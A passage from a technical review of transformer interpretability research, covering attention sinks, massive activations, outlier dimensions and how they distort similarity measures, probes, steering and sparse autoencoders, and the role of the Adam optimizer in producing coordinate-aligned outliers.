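| Multiplies the output by a learned factor that depends on the input | No |

The third and fourth variants both add a bias that depends on the query, but only the fourth also takes weight away from the real tokens. The fifth has no bias. This is good evidence that the scaling matters more than the constant, at least in small GPT-2 models.

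One of Sun, Chen and colleagues' failed designs fits this explanation less well. It fixed both k′ and v′ at zero, which also scales down the output by an amount that depends on the query, yet massive activations remained. This may be because the extra score is always zero, so a head can shut off only if every real score is far below zero. With a learned k′, the query can raise the extra score directly.

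*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero et al., 2025) proposes that sinks prevent attention from mixing tokens too much. Attention averages information across tokens, and after dozens of layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends mostly to a sink with a small value vector mixes in little from other tokens, so each token keeps more of its own information. This extends the do-nothing theory from a single head to the whole network.

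In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) calculated how much a head's attention pattern could amplify differences between tokens if the model applied it repeatedly. Li calls sinks dampers because most heads amplified these differences significantly less than the same attention weights did after shuffling. This was true of 86% of heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m and 99.7% of heads in Llama-3-8B.

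Li's calculation does not test Barbero and colleagues' theory, however, because it covers only where the attention goes and ignores the value vectors. If attention alone mattered, a strong sink would make all tokens more alike, because they would all copy the first one. The sink limits mixing between tokens only because its value vector is small and each token's own vector stays in the residual stream.

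Another proposal, from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, is that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text. When they trained a model only on predictions made after at least 1,024 tokens of context, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0% and perplexity did not get worse. They conclude that sinks mainly serve predictions from short contexts, where ignoring distant tokens is useful. But they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and they never trained this model on predictions that early, so the drop may partly reflect the measurement. When they raised the maximum context from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens but kept the short contexts, the ratio stayed at 46%. If sinks mainly prevented over-mixing, one might expect the ratio to rise with more tokens to mix.

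These theories overlap considerably, because a head that can reduce its own output also mixes less information between tokens and can ignore distant text. They disagree mainly about whether the constant itself is useful, and the GPT-2 experiments suggest that supplying it isn't the sink's main function.

### Does the sink depend on the spike?

In the forward-pass account so far, the spike causes the sink. Shi and colleagues defend this order, arguing that sinks result from spike tokens collapsing onto one direction and not from the softmax. In Qwen3-4B, the sink is prominent in layer 8, right after the spike appears. They acknowledge some sink in layer 7, although attention in that layer runs before the MLP that creates the spike. They attribute this earlier sink to a direction already present in the residual stream, so a sink can begin before a massive activation appears.

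In their main experiment, Shi and colleagues weakened the sink without removing it. In every attention layer after the spike appears, they zeroed the coordinates of the first token's input that had the largest gains. Zeroing 10% of the coordinates raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average on five benchmarks from 64.43 to 64.91, while zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.89. They conclude that sinks are useful but too rigid, so a model does best with weaker ones.

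The harm from complete removal is clear, but the benefit from weakening is small and doesn't appear everywhere. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same treatment without retraining slightly lowered all five scores. The choice of coordinates also matters. Zeroing the ones with the largest activations instead reduced Qwen3-4B's score on PIQA to 49.24%, which is no better than guessing, since each question has two answer options. The milder treatment presumably leaves most of the spike in place, so its small gains may have little to do with massive activations.

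A more direct test is to remove the spike and see whether the sink disappears too. Mao and colleagues removed it by changing the gating coordinate on the first token. Li held the three coordinates with massive activations at zero or at their median in every layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues instead trained new models with different normalization.

| Change | Model | Largest activation | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|
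| Gating coordinate set to −7.5 or below | LLaMA-3.2-1B | No longer massive | First token's share of attention: 0.89 → 0.46 |
| Three coordinates held fixed | Llama-3-8B | Removed | First token's share: 0.675 → 0.049 |
| Three coordinates held fixed | GPT-2 | Removed | First token's share: 0.547 → 0.550 |
| Three coordinates held fixed | Pythia-410m | Removed | First token's share: 0.640 → 0.713 |
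| Trained with extra normalization of each layer's output | Llama-style, 7B | 3,818 → 520 | Sink ratio: 46.0% → 44.7% |
| Trained with a squashing function in place of normalization | Llama-style, 7B | 3,818 → 153 | Sink ratio: 46.0% → 61.0% |

In Llama-3-8B, the sink nearly vanished, while attention from each token to itself and to the previous token hardly changed. Fixing three random coordinates had no visible effect.

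The result in LLaMA-3.2-1B is less clear. Not all of the remaining 0.46 is due to the sink, since early tokens have few others to attend to. In a ten-token sentence, spreading attention evenly would give the first token 29% on average. The sink also stayed at full strength for every value of the gating coordinate from −2.5 up. This is more puzzling, because that range includes zero, and ordinary tokens have values close to zero without becoming spike tokens. Either the rest of the first token's vector also helps trigger the spike, which would suggest that the trigger is a direction rather than a single coordinate, or the sink doesn't need a full-sized spike.

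In GPT-2 and Pythia, the sink doesn't need the massive activations at all. The activations still matter there, because Li's intervention more than doubled the loss in all three models, while fixing random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18. In GPT-2 and Pythia, they must therefore mostly do something other than maintain the sink.

Li attributes the difference to architecture. Llama uses RMSNorm and applies rotary position embeddings to all coordinates of its queries and keys, while GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm and handle position differently. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training data, and Li tested only one model with RMSNorm, on eight texts. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position, which gives its heads another way to recognize the first token. Pythia has no such vectors, so they can't fully explain the difference.

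Li argues that damage to a few coordinates could destroy the sinks in Llama but not in GPT-2 or Pythia, and therefore recommends taking the architecture into account when compressing models. But the loss rose sharply in all three, so those coordinates need careful handling in each of them.

The models trained from scratch show that even a Llama-style network can learn sinks without large spikes. A third variant reduced the largest activation to 92 and still had a sink ratio of 42.0%. All three variants predicted text at least as well as the standard model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that spikes and sinks occur together because of the usual design and neither requires the other.

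Attention sinks may also cause massive activations during training. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that gradients, the signals used to correct the model, flow backward along the same attention weights. A token that many others attend to therefore receives gradients from all of them. In the models they studied, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. RMSNorm shrinks the gradient roughly in proportion to the size of its input, so a massive activation protects earlier layers from this large gradient. In support of this, they found that V-scale, a change that weakens those gradients, suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place.

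These findings conflict less than they seem to, because some concern what a model learns during training and others concern what it depends on afterward. A model can learn a sink first and a spike in response, and then come to depend on the spike. Once trained, Llama-3-8B loses its sink when the spike is removed, even though a similar model could have learned to manage without the spike. The explicit-bias experiment on GPT-2 is also consistent with this. Giving the heads somewhere else to put their attention during training stopped the spike from forming, although removing the spike from a trained GPT-2 leaves the sink intact. The claim that massive activations cause attention sinks therefore describes some trained Llama models well, but it doesn't hold in general, since it is wrong for GPT-2 and Pythia.

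### Large numbers that say little about the text

In LLaMA2-7B, two of the 4,096 coordinates make up more than 99% of the squared length of the first token's vector. They carry almost no information about the text, because such large activations barely change from one text to another. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest activation averages −1,277.5 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 14.6. Ordinary activations are much smaller, but most of them vary by more than their own average, and this variation can carry information.

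The same thing happens in models that process images. Some vision transformers have register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that belong to no part of the image. In the largest model that Sun, Chen and colleagues tested, one register holds the massive activations and receives most of the attention from the token that summarizes the image. When they replaced every register's vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images, that model's accuracy stayed at 87.0%. This suggests that its accuracy doesn't depend on registers collecting information about each image as a whole, which is what their inventors thought registers did.

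So some of the largest activations in a transformer regulate attention and do not describe the input. This is true only of particular values on particular tokens, and the same coordinates may well carry ordinary information on most other tokens. Sinks survive a rotation of the residual stream because attention depends only on dot products between queries and keys, so the sink's constant vector does not need to lie along coordinate axes.

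## What information do outlier dimensions carry, and what do they distort?

An activation can matter to a model without carrying any information about the text. Write the value of a coordinate on one token as

x = μ + δ

where μ is the coordinate's average over many texts and δ is the token's departure from that average. Setting the coordinate to zero removes both parts, so if the model gets worse, it may have needed only the constant μ. Setting the coordinate to μ removes only δ, which shows whether the model uses the variation. A probe shows only whether a researcher can read a property from δ.

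For massive activations, only μ seems to matter, although Owen and colleagues point out that Sun, Chen and colleagues based this conclusion mainly on two LLaMA2 models. Outlier dimensions are large on most tokens, so they could carry more information about the text than massive activations can. But most experiments set these dimensions to zero, which can't separate the effect of μ from that of δ.

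### Outliers that favor common words

The clearest account of what outlier dimensions do concerns the last layer. Macocco and colleagues measured how often their eight models predicted the next word correctly when intact, with the last layer's outlier dimensions set to zero, and with all the other dimensions in that layer set to zero instead.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact (%) | Outliers zeroed (%) | Only outliers kept (%) |
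|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

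With only its 36 outliers left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" 15,272 times and "a" 5,015 times, and used 195 different tokens. It was occasionally right, since "the" and "a" are the correct answer for 7.5% of the passages. Zeroing the outliers instead raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116, because the model chose rare words more often.

A model scores each candidate token by taking the dot product of the last layer's vector with that token's row in an output table, so the score splits into two sums:

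score = (sum over outlier coordinates) + (sum over all other coordinates)

In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to the score of "the", whether the model predicts "the" or "States". When it predicts "the", the other 5,084 dimensions combined add about as much as the outliers do. When it predicts "States", the other dimensions outweigh the outliers' contribution to "the". The outliers therefore raise the scores of common words even when a rare word is coming, and the other dimensions have to offset this when a common word would be wrong.

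So these outliers mostly carry a constant fact about language in general, and zeroing them hurts the model because it removes that constant. But the values of some outlier coordinates also correlate with how common the predicted word is. Replacing the outliers with their averages would show how much this variation matters.

The explanation fits the first five models in the table. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outliers' contributions to the scores roughly cancel, which explains why removing them barely lowers accuracy. Removing Stable LM's outliers lowers its accuracy by 19 points, but the model then predicts fewer different tokens (1,821 instead of 8,029), so its outliers must do something else.

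### Reading a property from a single coordinate

Earlier work on small models made a stronger claim. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models, the largest with 410 million parameters, on five yes-or-no tasks such as judging whether a movie review is positive. In each fine-tuned model they kept only the coordinate with the highest variance and classified texts with a threshold:

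answer "yes" if x > μ + ε, otherwise "no"

They chose ε, and which side of the threshold meant "yes", by trying many values on the training data.

For GPT-2, this rule nearly matched the full model. The average score fell from 81.9 to 79.7, a relative loss of 2.85%, and the score on movie reviews fell only from 91.77 to 91.69. Average losses were larger for BERT (16%), DistilBERT and RoBERTa (19%), and Pythia-70M (13%). Pythia-410M lost nothing on one task, but on another it fell from 71.9 to 47.7, which is below chance.

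Where the rule works, the coordinate clearly holds readable information. But fine-tuning trains the model to make that label easy to read, so the result shows where fine-tuning put the answer and is weak evidence of what the coordinate held before. The largest outlier isn't always the best coordinate to use, either. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, the rule lost more than 22% in performance with BERT's largest outlier but only 0.56% with its fifth-largest.

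Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, looked for readable coordinates in larger models without task-specific training. They argue that extreme coordinates are "control knobs" that specialize in subjects such as biology or mathematics. Their test bed was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from which they took 50 questions per subject to find the coordinates and another 50 to test them. They ranked the coordinates by average size:

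s_j = average over layers and prompts of |average of h_j over the prompt's tokens|

where h_j is the value of coordinate j, and they kept the top 100.

Removing even one of these coordinates can greatly reduce accuracy. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 coordinates, answered 56.5% of the questions correctly. Zeroing its top-ranked coordinate in every layer lowered this by 11.4 percentage points. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the second-ranked coordinate lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 23.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

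It is less clear what the coordinates encode. The top-ranked one in Gemma, number 334, seems to mark topic words, but only with a modest increase over a large offset that other tokens share. Its value is 147.3 on "biology" in one prompt and 146.6 on "mathematics" in another, compared with 120.8 on an occurrence of "the" and 116.0 on a question mark. On the marker that starts every text, it is 2,043.9 in both the biology and mathematics prompts. The two values must match because the first token can attend only to itself.

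The ranking mixes constants of this kind with information about the subject. Coordinate 535 has a value of 932.1 on the start marker and at most about 15 on the other tokens in the published examples. In a 150-token prompt, the marker alone would add about 6 to the coordinate's average, which is more than half the score of the tenth-ranked coordinate for biology. Biology and mathematics also share eight of their top ten coordinates.

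The coordinates that do look specific to a subject have much smaller values. Coordinate 2106 peaks at about 40 to 50 on terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation", and 73% of the tokens that activate it most in biology questions are biology terms. Coordinate 1046 responds to numbers and symbols, and peaks at only 8.8 in one of the mathematics prompts. Roh and colleagues found that zeroing the fifth-ranked coordinate for a subject lowered the score by 3.37 points, compared with 1.89 points for the fifth-ranked coordinate of a random other subject. This is reasonable evidence that some fairly large coordinates carry information about the topic, but it doesn't show that massive activations do.

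To use the coordinates as knobs, they computed a steering vector v, the average activation on questions the model answered correctly minus the average on those it got wrong. They then added it only at the selected coordinates:

h′ = h + α (m ⊙ v)

where m is 1 for a selected coordinate and 0 for any other. Accuracy rose by 3.09 points on average, compared with 1.51 for adding the whole vector. The restricted version did better in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 18.

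These gains are hard to interpret. Each subject has 50 test questions, so the advantage over ordinary steering, which is under 2 points, amounts to less than one question per subject. Each method's score is also its best over all the settings tried, which favors settings that scored well by chance. The MMLU comparison has no baseline that steers an equal number of random coordinates, so it doesn't show that steering large coordinates works better than steering others.

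### Why unrelated vectors look alike

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Researchers often use it to judge whether a model treats two words or sentences as related.

Take the vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles. Now give both a third coordinate with the value 50. Their dot product is 12 − 12 + 2,500 = 2,500, and each has a squared length of 2,525, so the cosine is 2,500 / 2,525 = 0.990. Vectors that were exactly opposite fare little better:

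| First two coordinates | Cosine without the third | Cosine with a shared 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 |
| At right angles | 0 | 0.990 |
| Opposite | −1 | 0.980 |

The whole range from −1 to 1 has shrunk to the range from 0.98 to 1.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) showed that this happens in real models. In the last layer of XLNet, a 2019 language model whose vectors have 768 coordinates, coordinate 667 averages 180, while the others average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If two vectors are unrelated in the other coordinates, including coordinate 667 at 180 in both raises their cosine from about 0.01 to about 0.99.

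They also measured how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average was 0.98, and one coordinate supplied more than 99% of it. In the older Word2Vec and GloVe word vectors, the average was at most 0.13, and no coordinate supplied much more than a tenth of it. Researchers had described transformer activations as lying in a narrow cone, an effect that comes mostly from a few coordinates.

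Outlier coordinates vary across representations, and this changes which pairs look similar. If they were constant, they would narrow the range of cosine similarities but largely preserve their order. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosine similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. When they removed three from GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 23%.

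The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity may have little effect on the model's output. Zeroing them in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predicted words. A coordinate's size, its influence on the output and the information that can be read from it therefore need to be tested separately.

Standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation, was the remedy that worked best. Cosine similarities then agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in nearly all layers. The last layers, which had seemed to lose word meaning, did about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the average alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet because the outliers there vary so much.

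### How one token can dominate the variance

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Researchers use it to estimate how many dimensions a model really uses.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted how many components they needed to explain 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance in activations on English words.

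| Model and layer | Coordinates | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, first layer | 1,536 | 184 | 399 | 835 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, middle layer | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | 1,536 | 9 | 50 | 452 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer | 4,096 | 240 | 727 | 2,051 |

In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where activations reach about 8,000, one direction explains at least 90% of the variance. A single direction also dominates the variance in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B.

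A single token in a thousand can make the first principal component explain nearly all the variance. Suppose that one token has the value 8,000 along some direction and the other 999 have zero. The variance along that direction is about 0.001 × 8,000² = 64,000. If each of the model's 1,536 coordinates otherwise has a variance of 1, together they add about 1,536, so the first component explains roughly 98% of the total.

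Despite the collapse, a linear probe on that middle layer identified a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, with 95.9% accuracy. Accuracy was 91.3% in the first layer, where the variance was spread over hundreds of components. So the share of variance a direction explains is a poor guide to how much information it carries.

In these measurements, Llama-3-8B's activations peak at only 30 to 40, although the model does have massive activations. This is probably because Li and Subramani recorded only the words they wanted to classify. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a start marker before the text, and the massive activation falls on this marker, which is never one of those words. Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia normally have no such marker, so the massive activation falls on the first word of the sentence, which can be in the sample. If this explanation is right, much of the apparent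 difference in geometry between these models comes from whether the sample includes the first token.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one very long vector must have this effect. Stack the vectors of all the tokens in a text as the rows of a matrix X. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Then

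σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of X, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The proof is short. For any unit vector u, the squared length of Xu adds up how far all the tokens extend along u, and σ₁² is the largest value this sum can take. Choosing u along the first token's vector already gives M + αR.

For example, suppose the first token's vector has length 3,000 and the other 99 each have length 20. Then M, the first token's squared length, is 9,000,000, and R, the sum of the others' squared lengths, is 39,600. Even if all the others are at right angles to the first (α = 0), one direction holds about 99.6% of the total squared length.

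To test this, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP layer's contribution to the first token in Llama-3-8B, which stopped the massive activation from forming. They used entropy to measure how evenly the squared length spreads over directions, with values near zero when one direction dominates. After the removal, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

They conclude that the middle layers compress information, and cite as evidence that probes often do best there. But the theorem would hold even if the other tokens' vectors pointed in every possible direction, so it doesn't show that those tokens carry less information. The computation in the middle layers explains the probe results better than the length of one vector does.

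An outlier dimension with the same value on every token raises the cosine similarity between tokens, but it doesn't affect principal component analysis, which subtracts the average first. Subtracting the average doesn't remove a massive activation that occurs on only a few tokens, because those tokens are still far from the average.

### Effects on probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

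Outliers can distort the results of all three tools. The examples below follow from the tools' formulas, but the size of each effect in practice depends on the model and on how researchers prepare the data.

**Probes.** Researchers usually penalize large probe weights to prevent overfitting. Li and Subramani used ridge regression, which has the solution

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where the rows of X are activations, Y holds the labels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Along a principal direction in which the squared activations sum to s², the penalty multiplies the weight by

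s² / (s² + λ)

This is close to 1 for an outlier direction and smaller for directions in which activations vary little. If an outlier happens to correlate with the label, perhaps because it responds to punctuation, the penalty barely reduces the probe's reliance on it.

Rescaling can make this worse. Suppose a useful direction has s² = 64,000 and λ is 0.01, so the penalty is negligible. If a researcher divides all activations by the largest one, a single token's value of 8,000, then s² falls to 0.001 and the same penalty removes 91% of the weight on that direction.

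Researchers often set the strength of a steering vector relative to the average length of the activations, which a single outlier can inflate. If the first token's activation has length 3,000 and the other 99 have length 20, the average is about 50. A steering vector set to 10% of that average has length 5, which is 25% of the length of an ordinary activation. The outlier itself is much harder to steer. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles turns an ordinary activation by 27 degrees and the first token's by 0.2 degrees.

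The steering vector itself can also contain an outlier. Suppose a researcher averages the activations over all tokens of each text, then compares texts that have some property with texts that don't. In LLaMA2-7B, a first token with the value 2,622 in one coordinate adds 52 to that coordinate's average in a 50-token text, but only 44 in a 60-token text. If the texts with the property have 50 tokens and the others have 60, the difference of means has an entry of about 9 that reflects only length, while a typical activation is 0.2. The vectors that Roh and colleagues built from averages over whole prompts could have this problem if the averages included the start marker.

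There is little direct evidence on how much outliers weaken steering. The abstract of *Model Internal Sleuthing* links the collapse in middle layers to less effective steering, but the detailed results hardly support this. Steering changed the probe's prediction in 98 to 100% of cases in most models at all depths, and the one clear exception, DeBERTa-v3-Large, has no collapse. The test measured only whether the probe's prediction changed, not whether the model generated different text.

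**Sparse autoencoders.** Training an SAE minimizes squared reconstruction error, which gives long vectors far more influence than short ones. For a first token of length 3,000, an error of just 1% adds 30² = 900 to the total. Leaving out an ordinary token of length 20 adds only 400. Training therefore pushes the SAE to reproduce the first token precisely before it learns much about the others. The usual measure of success, the share of squared length captured, is also misleading. In the example with 99 ordinary tokens, an SAE that reproduced only the first token would score 99.6%.

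For these reasons, researchers often exclude the first token when they train or evaluate such tools. This loses little information because the token's vector is nearly the same for every text. In models where periods, newlines or common words also have massive activations, a better rule is to exclude every token whose vector is, say, more than ten times as long as the median. Excluded tokens still have to stay in the model's input because other tokens may use them as attention sinks. Coordinates that are large on most tokens have to be handled separately, by subtracting averages or standardizing.

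### Large on one axis, or large in one direction

An outlier has two properties that are easy to confuse. It is concentrated on a coordinate axis, because one coordinate is much larger than the others. It also concentrates variance or length in one direction, because many vectors extend far along that direction or a few extend extremely far.

Whether a vector has outlier coordinates depends on the coordinate system. A rotation can turn (100, 0, 0, 0) into (50, 50, 50, 50), which has the same length but no outlier coordinate. With 4,096 coordinates, a rotation can spread a single value of 2,622 evenly, so that each coordinate has a magnitude of about 41.

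Directional concentration doesn't depend on the coordinate system. Rotating all the vectors together preserves their lengths, the angles between them, and the singular values in the theorem.

| Quantity | Effect of rotating all vectors together |
|---|---|
| Largest entry of a vector | Usually changes |
| Share of the cosine that one coordinate supplies | Usually changes |
| Result of standardizing each coordinate | Usually changes |
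| Length of a vector | Stays the same |
| Cosine similarity of two vectors | Stays the same |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | Stays the same |

Outlier coordinates and a dominant direction can each occur without the other. The vectors (100, 0, 0, 0), (0, 100, 0, 0), (0, 0, 100, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 100) each have an outlier coordinate, but no single direction dominates the set. Vectors close to (50, 50, 50, 50) all point in nearly the same direction, but have no outlier coordinates.

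The distinction also limits what experiments on single coordinates can prove. Zeroing coordinate 334 in Gemma removes everything along that axis, including part of any feature whose direction is only partly aligned with it. To show that the axis itself is special, an experiment would have to compare it with directions that mix several coordinates.

Rounding error depends on the largest entry, so a rotation that spreads an outlier over many coordinates can solve the quantization problem. The rotation doesn't remove the misleading cosine similarities or the single dominant component, because a first-token vector of length 3,000 still has length 3,000 afterward.

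## How does training produce outliers, and why do they sit on single coordinates?

Rotating a transformer's residual stream and weights together doesn't change what the model computes. So every model with an outlier on one coordinate has infinitely many equivalent models that spread the same value over all coordinates. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, outliers would almost never line up with a coordinate. They usually do, so something in training must treat coordinates differently from other directions.

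A feature could be huge without lying along a single coordinate, so the size of outliers and their alignment with coordinates need separate explanations. The optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, seems to be the main cause of the alignment. Attention sinks and weight decay explain much of the size of massive activations.

### How kurtosis detects special coordinates

Elhage and colleagues wanted a test for a privileged basis that didn't depend on a threshold for what counts as large. They chose kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the entries of one token's vector,

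kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − x̄)²)²

where x̄ is the average entry. Samples from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3. Suppose a vector has 1,280 entries, and all but one come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the last entry is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. If one entry supplied the vector's entire length, it would be about 1,280.

Without a privileged basis, the kurtosis of the activations should be about 3, the value for a normal distribution. Each feature would lie along a random direction. The standard way to draw a random direction is to sample every coordinate from the same normal distribution and scale the resulting vector to length one, so its coordinates look like normal samples. An activation is a weighted sum of these directions, and a weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal.

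A kurtosis well above 3 therefore means that some coordinates are special. Features could also lie along coordinates and have normally distributed strengths, so a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out special coordinates. Kurtosis also doesn't measure a vector's length. A random rotation would bring the kurtosis of LLaMA2-7B's massive activations down to about 3 without changing the length of the first token's vector.

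### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Elhage and colleagues ran 128 texts of 1,024 tokens through a model with 200 million parameters and counted the coordinates that ever exceeded 6 in magnitude. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them, out of 1,280. The activations' kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activations.

LayerNorm was one possible cause of outliers on single coordinates, because it subtracts the average entry and has a separate gain for each coordinate. A version of RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates works the same way in any rotated coordinate system. A model trained with this version performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

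Another possible cause was floating-point arithmetic. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features on separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers randomly rotated the residual stream of the trained single-gain model and adjusted its matrices to match. The loss, originally about 3.02, rose by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds, so the trained model doesn't need its particular coordinates.

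Precision could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applies the same rotation when it reads from the residual stream and the inverse of that rotation when it writes back. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write uses a different rotation.

| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis of the vectors that layers compute with |
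|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
| Shared rotation | About 3 | Similar to the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, which is evidence against the precision theory. In the shared-rotation model, the outliers followed the coordinates of the weight matrices, even though these were no longer the coordinates of the stream. With independent rotations, the layers shared no coordinates, and the outliers nearly disappeared. Strong outliers therefore seem to require many layers that favor the same axes.

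Elhage and colleagues tentatively blamed Adam, their optimizer, because it was the strongest remaining operation that handles each coordinate separately. They did not train a model without it.

### Why Adam favors coordinates

At each training step, the computer calculates the gradient g, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and s for its square, and takes the step

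−η · m / (√s + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. Because of the division by √s, a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as far as a weight with a large one.

Take two weights whose first gradient is (3, 4). SGD changes them by −η(3, 4). Adam changes them by −η(1, 1), because on the first step m and √s have the same size for each weight. Now describe the same weights along the axes u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, −0.6), where the gradient is (5, 0):

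| Optimizer | Step in the original axes | Step computed along u and v, then converted back |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | −η(3, 4) | −η(3, 4) |
| Adam | −η(1, 1) | −η(0.6, 0.8) |

SGD is rotation-equivariant, meaning that it takes the same step even if the coordinate axes are rotated. Adam's step depends on the axes, so Adam can give individual coordinates a special role that the architecture does not.

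The most direct test is to train the same model with both optimizers. A 12-million-parameter transformer trained with Adam on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic children's stories, reached an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of more than 100. When the model was trained using SGD with momentum, which averages gradients over time, its excess kurtosis stayed near 0, but it took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

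Kaul and colleagues found a similar contrast in GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70.5 with RMSProp, which, like Adam, scales updates using a running average of squared gradients. It was only 5.0 with SGD with momentum and 3.2 with plain SGD, though these two models trained for eight times as long as the other two. The model trained with momentum SGD had the best perplexity of the four, so poor training doesn't explain its low kurtosis.

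### Giving the optimizer other axes

Since SGD is too slow for large language models, researchers have looked for ways to keep Adam's speed but remove its preference for coordinates. Kaul and colleagues' OrthoAdam does this by rotating the gradient with a random orthogonal matrix Q, computing Adam's step there and rotating the step back:

step = Qᵀ · Adam(Q g)

Each set of weights has its own Q, which stays fixed throughout training. OrthoAdam still has preferred axes, but they are random and differ between sets of weights, much as in the independent-rotations model.

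SOAP, another optimizer, takes its axes from the gradients themselves. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, show that SOAP and several related optimizers share a common form. Leaving out running averages, and rotating only one side of a weight matrix with gradient G, it is

step = −η R · f(Rᵀ G)

The columns of R are the eigenvectors of G Gᵀ, and in SOAP, f is Adam's rule. If a rotation Q turns G into QG, then R becomes QR. RᵀG stays the same, so the step is also multiplied by Q. This kind of optimizer is therefore rotation-equivariant and does not favor any fixed axes.

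In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024), He, Noci and colleagues tested SOAP with a new architecture called the Outlier Protected block. The block has no normalization before its attention and MLP layers. To keep training stable, it scales down what each layer adds to the residual stream and prevents attention scores from growing too large. They trained models with the design of OPT-125m, a small Meta model, and then rounded the weights and activations to 8 bits.

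| Block | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity before rounding | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Adam, default settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Standard | Adam, higher learning rate and no dropout | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier Protected | Adam, higher learning rate and no dropout | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

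(This kurtosis compares each coordinate's typical size over many tokens, so its minimum is 1, reached when all coordinates are equally large.)

The often-quoted contrast between 14.87 and 63.4 reflects several changes at once, and the 63.4 is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 50 over three rounding runs. Comparing rows with the same training settings is fairer. In the standard block, replacing Adam with SOAP lowered the 8-bit perplexity from 59.0 to 16.43, though the SOAP-trained model was also better before rounding.

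Changing only the architecture also reduced outliers. At 7 billion parameters, the Outlier Protected block matched the standard block's loss over 6 billion tokens of training with Adam. Its kurtosis stayed below 10, while the standard block's exceeded 600. Adam is not the only cause, because normalization layers also make outliers worse, even when they have no learned gain. A higher learning rate produced larger outliers, and a larger ε, which makes Adam's steps less uniform, produced smaller ones.

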